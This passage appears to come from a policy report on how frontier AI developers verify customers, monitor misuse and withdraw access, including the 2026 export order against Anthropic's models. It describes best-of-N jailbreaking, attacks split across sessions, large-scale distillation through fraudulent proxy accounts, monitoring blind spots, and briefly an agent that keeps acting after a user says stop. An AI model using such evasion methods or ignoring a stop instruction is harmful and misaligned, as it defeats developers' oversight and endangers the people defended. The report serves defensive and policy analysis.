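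Customers of Microsoft's and Google's clouds should also find out who is selling them the model. Google both holds the account records and controls the model when it sells Gemini on its own cloud. When a cloud company sells another company's model, the two have to agree on who checks the customer and who responds to misuse, and the customer may never see that agreement.

### Products built on a model

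The developer knows least about people who use its model inside another company's product. AWS lists more than two dozen of its own services that may contain generative AI features running on Bedrock, including Amazon Connect, which companies use for customer service. A shopper who contacts a retailer might reach the developer's model through the retailer and AWS, and only the retailer would have any idea who the shopper was.

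OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer that builds a product responsible for what the product's users do. If a user with an account under the customer's contract breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow to act. But many products send all their users' requests through the same API key. OpenAI might then have to cut off every user to stop one, or leave the customer to deal with the misuse.

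The table shows who can identify a user and who can stop them in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who knows the user's identity | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys directly from OpenAI | The company knows the employee; OpenAI knows the company and its approved accounts | The company or OpenAI |
| Daybreak through Bedrock | The company knows the employee; OpenAI has vetted the company; AWS knows the account holder | The company, OpenAI or AWS |
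| Claude through Bedrock | The company knows the employee; AWS knows the account holder; Anthropic can ask for proof | The company, Anthropic or AWS |
| Mistral model through Bedrock | The company knows the employee; AWS knows the account holder and may tell Mistral | The company or AWS |
| Managed service from a Daybreak partner | The partner knows its own staff and the client | The partner or OpenAI |
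| Product with a model inside | The product's maker, if it checks | The maker can stop one user; the developer may have to stop the whole product |

The drafts in Congress do not settle who should check the last kind of user. The FRONTIER Act places its duties on developers. An emergency order under the bill would also bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, which would probably include a cloud company that kept selling a suspended model after hearing of the order. It is less clear how such an order would affect a software maker with thousands of users and a contract signed months earlier. The executive order contains nothing on resellers.

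Until a law says which company must verify users, each company in the chain can assume that another one has done it. The developer could prevent this with a contract that requires the product's maker to verify anyone who uses a dangerous function and to attach a code for that user to each request. The developer could then block a single user's code without learning the user's name, and ask the maker for the name only if the misuse was serious.

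### What the government may ask of trusted partners

The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in WSGR Data Advisor that officials may ask companies to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration in return for early access to a model as trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. The firm does not say what kind of information, and the order does not list any. Officials might want to know which systems a company runs, what flaws the model found in them and how quickly the company repaired them.

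Some reporting to the government would be useful, because its clearinghouse for software flaws works only if companies report what they find. But a company that reports an unrepaired flaw has to trust every official who can read the report. It should ask beforehand who those officials are, whether agencies may use the flaw for their own operations, how long they will keep the information, and whether the company can leave the arrangement without losing access to the model. A company that tests clients' systems also needs their permission to report the flaws it finds there.

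Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise AI developers that staying out of the voluntary framework could hurt their chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Companies with federal contracts may have even less choice. Wilson Sonsini notes that directives from the cybersecurity agency CISA bind only federal agencies, but that agencies often copy them into their contracts.

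OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order or similar document before it gives US authorities information about a user, and a warrant or equivalent before it gives them the content of requests, except in emergencies. A partner that shares the same material voluntarily, rather than in response to a legal demand, gives up the protection of these requirements.

### Planning for the loss of a model

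Customers can suddenly lose access to a model through no fault of their own. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market for almost three weeks. Government reviews can also delay a model's release. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* recommends that companies list the AI tools they use, identify which ones a review could delay, and specify in their contracts who bears the cost of a delay.

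Standard contracts put most of that cost on the customer. On Bedrock, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, and AWS can end a preview at any time and may delete the customer's content. If OpenAI makes a change that materially reduces its service, the customer has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving. That right was still in the contract in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from the tracker ConductAtlas. But leaving may be expensive. Under the May 2025 version, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend would immediately owe the rest unless it was terminating for cause, and the agreement does not make clear whether a reduced service counts as cause. Before signing, a large customer could negotiate the right to a refund or a pause in payments.

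A company that loses access to its model during an attack needs a second model more than a refund. The second model should come from another developer, because a company that buys Claude both directly and through Bedrock could lose it in both places at once. The company should also get any special approval in advance, because a review that takes days or weeks is too slow during an incident. An open-weight model on the company's own computers is a good last resort because nobody can switch it off remotely, though it will probably be weaker.

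Marlpit could start by ranking its uses of the model by how long each can be interrupted. If the nightly code scan stops for a week, the engineers can catch up later. If the model is helping to remove an intruder from the network, Marlpit needs a replacement within the hour and staff who can do the work without a model. It should store its instructions and the model's findings on its own systems so that a new model or a person can take over.

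The customer should also practise switching to its reserve model. One morning every few months, the owner could turn Daybreak off without warning, and the team could see how far it gets with the reserve. This short test would show whether the second account still works, whether anyone remembers how to use it, and which programs fail without alerting anyone. Planned retirements are also a good time to practise. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so the few customers who still use that model know when they will need another.

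## Detecting misuse and withdrawing access

Once a customer has passed the identity check, the developer can discover misuse only by monitoring how the account is used. Doing this well requires storing some of what customers send, but many businesses, especially in regulated industries, want the developer to store nothing.

### What developers look for

A filter that checks requests one at a time misses attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. An attacker can also divide a job into harmless-looking parts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's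 software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Developers compare an account's requests with its stated purpose, its past use and the behaviour of other accounts. Most warning signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests outside the approved purpose | A false application, or an employee misusing the access | A new client or a new kind of system |
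| Requests from a new place | A stolen or lent account | Travel, or a move to another data centre |
| A sudden rise in volume | A stolen API key, or distillation | A large contract, or a faulty program repeating itself |
| Many accounts with the same prompts, timing or payment method | One buyer behind false accounts | Colleagues using the same template |

The developer needs a specific purpose on file to notice requests outside it. If the hospital testers from earlier sections had written only "security research" on their application, almost any request would fit. A reviewer would notice an analyst asking about bank transfers if the application had named infusion-pump servers.

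A stolen account still has the correct name and permissions, so its behaviour is often the only evidence of the theft. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the attempted misuse the company saw in the months before September 2026 involved business customers' stolen credentials. Developers also watch for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop.

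### False accounts used for distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes the best-documented misuse of this kind. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted to copy | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
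|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to steer around censored topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer vision and the use of tools by agents | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

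Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A limit on each account's requests would not have helped much. The accounts averaged roughly 690 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the campaigns, but over 90 days that would be fewer than eight a day, which is less than many ordinary users send. Moonshot used its accounts more heavily, making 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at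 coordinated times.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic learned a lot from watching, but a developer that lets a campaign continue also gives away more training data. Anthropic doesn't say how long it waited before banning the accounts.

Anthropic competes with the three laboratories it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. It did not publish the underlying records. None of the laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. But other companies described similar behaviour. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed large-scale extraction that month, and that OpenAI told a House committee DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.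 The campaigns therefore seem likely to have taken place, but it is much less certain how much they improved the laboratories' models.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to recognise distillation and began working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes that fraudsters had used most. This complicates controlled distribution because independent researchers and small firms also depend on these routes.

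### From an alert to a suspension

Automated systems usually raise the first alert. Under Anthropic's rules for its strongest models, employees normally can't read stored conversations. If the system flags one, someone from a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm.

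The reviewer might dismiss the alert, ask the customer for an explanation, limit the account or suspend it. If the review takes hours, the developer has to decide what the account can do in the meantime. Suspending it during the review stops a thief sooner but may interrupt an honest customer's work.

Suppose p is the probability that the account is in an attacker's hands. H is the harm the developer would prevent by suspending an attacker during the review, and C is the cost of wrongly suspending an honest customer for the same time. Immediate suspension is better when

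pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful suspension costs $5,000 and an attacker would do $500,000 of damage, the developer should suspend the account when there is about a 1% chance of an attack. If the attacker could do only $1,000 of damage, the developer should wait until the chance is about 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why an account that can produce working exploits should be suspended at a much lower probability of attack than one that only reads logs.

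A 1% threshold also means 99 out of 100 accounts suspended right at the threshold would belong to honest customers. This is tolerable only if the review is fast and the notice doesn't accuse anyone. The developer can reduce C by returning the account to standard safeguards instead of closing it, so the hospital testers could still read logs and install patches while they waited. C would be far higher if the testers were responding to an attack at the time, so the developer should give them a way to report an emergency.

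To appeal, a customer needs to know roughly what caused the suspension, but a detailed explanation would teach attackers what to avoid. OpenAI asks Daybreak customers whose defensive work is blocked to send the reference number of the blocked request and a short, redacted description of the task. It tells them not to include exploit targets or other companies' confidential data unless it asks for them. This protects the customers' clients, but the first person to consider the appeal may not see the evidence needed to decide it.

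Developers sometimes report misuse outside the company. American law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also shared technical signs of the distillation campaigns with the authorities, cloud companies and other AI developers. Sharing helps because a proxy network banned by one developer can move to another. However, an honest customer wrongly named in a warning could lose access everywhere, so whoever shares warnings should also send corrections.

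### Mythos Preview and the contractor

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would receive it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relies on documents and one unnamed person. The group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

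One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group also worked out where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The company does not appear to have published the outcome, so the access is not officially confirmed.

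If the reports are accurate, outsiders spent at least two weeks using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Checks on the fifty or so partners could not have stopped them, because the group never applied for access. A filter for cyberattacks would have had little to detect, since the group used the model for other things. With so few authorised organisations, Anthropic could have looked for users who weren't on the list. This is harder when the intruder has a contractor's access, so developers should approve suppliers' employees by name, for a limited time, as they do for customers' staff.

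### The Daybreak Blue verification fault

A developer may also withdraw access because of its own mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of the verification fault described earlier, and emailed them asking them to verify again. Other users did not have to repeat the check.

OpenAI has not said when the removals happened, how many accounts they affected or what went wrong. The forum complaint mentioned earlier, from a user who lost access on 19 August, suggests that at least some happened around then.

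If the fault let people in without a proper check, OpenAI was right to remove their access before checking them again. It handled the next step less well, because passing the corrected check did not guarantee that a user would get access back. OpenAI could have reviewed these users' applications first and promised to restore access to anyone who passed, unless it found a new reason to refuse. It did let users reply to the email if they could not restart the process.

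OpenAI could also publish the number of accounts affected and the share whose owners later passed. A high share would suggest most of the people removed were honest, while a low one might mean the original check admitted many people it should have refused.

### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. The developer can still screen each request as it arrives, but can't compare today's requests with last week's.

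On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements. The rule applies on every platform, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform the data stays in the cloud company's environment. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic predicted that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

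OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping businesses' data. The system, Private Safety Processing, works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026):

1. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls.
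2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and share some of them if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review. The company was testing the system with early customers in August and has since added it to its developer documentation.

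The documentation also describes two exceptions to zero data retention, which OpenAI can apply to particular models after notifying the customer in writing. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can use when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read requests that its classifiers have flagged. Advance notice is fair to honest customers, but it also warns dishonest ones, who can then stop or move elsewhere.

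Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud storage, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Until the service was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. This meant accepting weaker monitoring of those customers for a time, less than three months after Anthropic had made retention compulsory.

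The table compares the main arrangements. The first row is for customers who buy directly from Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
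| OpenAI, Private Retention | On OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | No one at OpenAI unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now need their own staff to review alerts. A small firm may not have people to do this, as a large bank does, and an alert about a stolen key is of little use if nobody reads it until after the weekend.

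Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief or a single employee, but a company that is itself a front can ignore them. OpenAI's system handles this case better in theory, because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of the alert and can suspend the account. But it would have to act without seeing the requests, and if it suspended an honest customer, it could discover the mistake only after the customer shared its records.

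Storing each customer's content separately may also make it harder to find one attacker working through several companies. The developer still has account details, payment records and other metadata, which were the main evidence in Anthropic's distillation cases. Zero retention therefore probably hides a single customer who slowly assembles an attack better than it hides a network of false accounts. That customer might also avoid detection where logs are kept for 30 days, by spreading the work over several months.

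Anthropic's *API and data retention* still requires 30 days of data retention for its Mythos and Fable models unless a customer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or Anthropic expressly permits otherwise. This seems a reasonable default, but a developer that monitors customers this closely should also publish how many alerts its reviewers confirm. Without that figure, customers can't judge whether the loss of privacy makes anyone safer.

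### Proposed standards for limiting extraction

Some partners and testers receive more than a model's ordinary answers. They might also get its internal states, or the probabilities it assigned to every possible next word. This information makes the model much easier to copy. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a technical check each time such information is about to leave the developer's protected servers.

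Authentication doesn't stop an approved partner from trying to take more than its agreement allows. A rate limit caps the number of requests, but an attacker may bypass it if the counter is ordinary software. Suppose a partner is allowed to collect 100 sensitive outputs and has already taken 60. Someone who controls the server could restore a copy of the system from before the first output, which would reset the counter to zero and allow another 100.

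Under Das's proposal, the model can compute a sensitive output, but the output stays inside the protected system until a final checkpoint approves its release. The checkpoint verifies that the specific release is authorised and deducts one unit from an allowance that restoring an old copy cannot reset. Every possible exit needs the same control, including debugging tools and direct connections between chips, because an attacker would otherwise use an unguarded one.

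Other draft standards would create signed receipts for completed requests. The receipts would help investigators, but Das points out that an answer can still reach the user without one.

The proposal is an individual's draft from August 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has not been adopted as a standard. Das acknowledges that the proposal does not prevent distillation from ordinary answers, so it would have done little against the campaigns Anthropic described, which collected answers through normal customer access. It is more relevant to trusted partners, who are more likely to receive the sensitive kinds of output.

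### Insiders, resold accounts and stolen weights

Identity rules rarely stop an approved insider's first misuse, because the insider has a real name and a valid reason to sign in. The rules make it easier to find the person afterwards, if the customer has recorded which employee assigned each task. The developer can also limit the damage by giving each person only the access they need for their work, and by asking for a second employee's approval before the most dangerous tasks.

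Identity rules work better against resellers that need many accounts. If every account had to belong to a different verified person, the proxy network Anthropic described would have needed more than 20,000 people willing to lend or sell their identities, and it probably could not have replaced banned accounts so quickly. But the developer would have to apply the rule to every way of getting access, including student offers and cloud platforms, or resellers would use whichever was easiest. The rule also does little to stop one verified person from renting out one account. To catch that, the developer would have to notice a change in how the account was used, and a careful renter could keep the change small.

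Identity rules can help prevent the theft of model weights if the developer applies them to the employees and suppliers who can reach the files. They do nothing once a thief has a working copy, because that copy runs without an account. The developer can still warn the government and the makers of important software about what the stolen model can do. It can also give defenders wider access to its own copy, since restricting access would no longer keep the model from the thief.

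## Complying when a government orders access restricted

A government may also order a developer to withdraw access, even from customers who have done nothing wrong. The first known American case came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off every customer within hours.

### From the order to its withdrawal

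Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, described earlier. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied, but argued that recalling models over such a narrow finding would essentially halt new releases by every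 frontier developer.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a different account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic had a chance to solve it first.

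Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Amazon had found. If so, foreign spies could have found them with other models. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have worried more about what else the technique might make possible than about those flaws.

Pressure to lift the order grew quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government.

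Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. The more dangerous version therefore returned first, presumably because the department could list the organisations that would use it.

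On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Besides training the new classifier described earlier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for tests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

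### "Is-informed" letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It usually acts through public rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

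Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

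The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country. Under the rule, an American company that shows controlled source code to a German engineer in California, for example, has exported the code to Germany.

The rule fits model weights fairly well, because an employee who can copy them has the technology itself. It is much less clear that the rule fits a customer who types a question and reads the answer, because the customer never sees the weights or the code. BIS said in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to remote access,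 which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

One possible reply from the government is that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the rules exclude from deemed exports even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

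The other reply, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks. This seems the better argument, but it covers only dangerous answers, not an accountant's spreadsheet. A ban on all foreign use would therefore make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

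No court has decided whether the order went beyond the 2018 act. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, argued that it did but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer.

### What officials told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement with fewer checks than it applies to a single licence application.

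Lawmakers had already questioned this. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the letter with the twelve questions, cites a section of the 2018 act that requires interagency review and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler's answer explains how BIS normally handles is-informed letters, but not why the department could skip the review and notice when it also relied on its power over emerging technologies.

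Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but the department has not publicly shown that these had one.

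Members of both parties were uneasy. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Asked whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, Kessler replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

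### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

This is plausible because ordinary account details, such as a customer's email address, billing country, payment card and approximate location, don't show citizenship. A filter based on cards or locations would admit an Indian student in Boston who pays with an American card, even though the order covered that student. It would also block an American in Paris who pays with a French card, whom the order didn't cover.

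Checking passports would not have shown who was allowed to use the models either. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under the export rules, so an Indian engineer with a green card could use the models, but one with the same passport and a temporary work visa could not. A driving licence usually shows neither citizenship nor immigration status. Anthropic had also begun identity checks only two months earlier, and only for select users.

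Business accounts are even harder, because the developer often knows the company but not its staff. If Anthropic had approved Legion as an American customer, Legion's employees in Canada would have kept their access.

Even a good check would let some foreign persons through. Suppose ten million people in the United States use a model, 500,000 of them are foreign persons, and the check catches 99.9% of those. It would still let in 500. The letter set no acceptable error rate, and it threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A company in that position has good reason to shut down more than the order requires.

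Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown gave millions of Americans a reason to object to an order aimed at foreigners. But the practical problem seems to have been real, because the department's second letter exempted everyone who worked at the listed organisations instead of asking the organisations to separate their foreign employees from the rest.

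### What selective compliance would take

To keep serving Americans under a similar order, a developer would have to prepare before the order arrived. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that companies find out which foreign employees and contractors can reach a restricted model, including through software that calls it automatically. Applied to the developer itself, this means having:

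- a record of whether each user is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreign person, with documents to support it and a date for checking again
- sign-in methods strong enough to show that the person using the account is the one on record
- contracts that make business customers admit only eligible staff, and a way to identify the person behind a program's or agent's request
- the same controls at cloud companies and in products built on the model
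- a switch that moves everyone else to an unrestricted model
- a list of employees who can use the model internally or reach its weights
- staff who can apply for export licences, and logs showing when each person's access ended

Restricting access for the developer's own staff may be the hardest part of complying. Rozenshtein warns that excluding foreign employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Anthropic waited two weeks for an exemption for its foreign staff. A developer could reduce the damage by making sure enough eligible engineers know how to run each model and repair its safeguards, and by requesting a staff exemption on the first day.

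Customers also need to know which of their systems use a restricted model. A company might block Fable in its chat tool but forget a sales program that automatically uses the newest Claude model. Greenberg Traurig advises checking model names, aliases and fallback settings, and keeping a record of which model replaced the restricted one.

All this is feasible for a few thousand verified security professionals. For a public model, it would mean collecting every user's immigration status, which is a serious intrusion to prepare for an order that may never be issued. A sensible compromise is to collect it in advance only from organisations that could not safely lose access to the model, such as hospitals and power companies, and to accept that an order would cut off everyone else.

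Nationality also has little to do with the danger officials described. If the jailbreak worked, an American criminal could use it as well as a foreign one. Blocking only foreign nationals, even perfectly, would have left the American with access and cut off a Canadian hospital's security team. Officials who rely on export law have to restrict access by nationality, even when a better safeguard for all users would address the risk more directly.

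### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June letter clearly required a licence, but only for two models and only for foreigners. The wider dispute is whether American developers now need government permission to release any frontier model, even though Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing.

The Center for American Progress argues that the June order, the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the administration did not seem to know what standards a developer would have to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after customers had begun to depend on the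 model.

Officials' statements support this argument. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler's reply was hard to distinguish from a threat. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

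The administration denies that developers need permission (see the earlier section on release stages). Kessler presented the June restrictions as a response to a specific security risk and a step towards objective standards. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House still favoured self-regulation in September. According to Just Security, the executive order could not have created compulsory licensing because it cited no statute that would allow it.

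The administration is right about the law. Anthropic has not needed an export licence to serve its customers since 30 June, and OpenAI could have refused to delay GPT-5.6 without breaking the executive order. But a developer that launches against officials' wishes risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received, and a court may not rule until the commercial damage is done. For a company planning a release, this is close to licensing, except that an ordinary licence applicant knows what to submit and when to expect an answer.

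It is less certain that the government has a general system, because the public evidence is mainly one order and one request, along with anonymous accounts of later approvals. In June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials may have seen Anthropic's case as exceptional, or they may have singled out a company the Pentagon was already fighting in court. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, but without published criteria outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

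### Free speech and licensing

A law that makes people get official permission before they speak is called a prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow one under the First Amendment. Whether this protects AI models depends partly on whether the government restricts their weights or their answers.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers also use source code to express ideas to one another. If so, courts would have little reason to treat a file of weights as speech. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. On that view, the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to tailor it narrowly.

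The free-speech argument is stronger for a model's answers. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source, and on developers' right to make editorial choices about training data and guardrails. The first right belongs to the reader, so it applies even if the model is not a speaker. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* objects that a model's answers are not well understood as communication between humans, since a chatbot can express an opinion that nobody at the developer holds. It still accepts that some laws on AI outputs could be unconstitutional.

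In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, but they would still treat limits on open release or API access as a prior restraint by an administrative agency. They think Congress would have to authorise such limits.

These arguments make the department's June restrictions on access to hosted models harder to defend than its restrictions on weights. Export law fits weights best, and the claim that weights are speech is relatively weak. Hosted access is a poor fit for export law, and users have a stronger claim that the government is keeping information from them.

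Legion made a related argument in its lawsuit, claiming that Fable and its answers were "informational materials". The law on economic sanctions bars the government from controlling such materials, to protect free access to ideas. The export regulations also contain an exception for widely distributed software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic.

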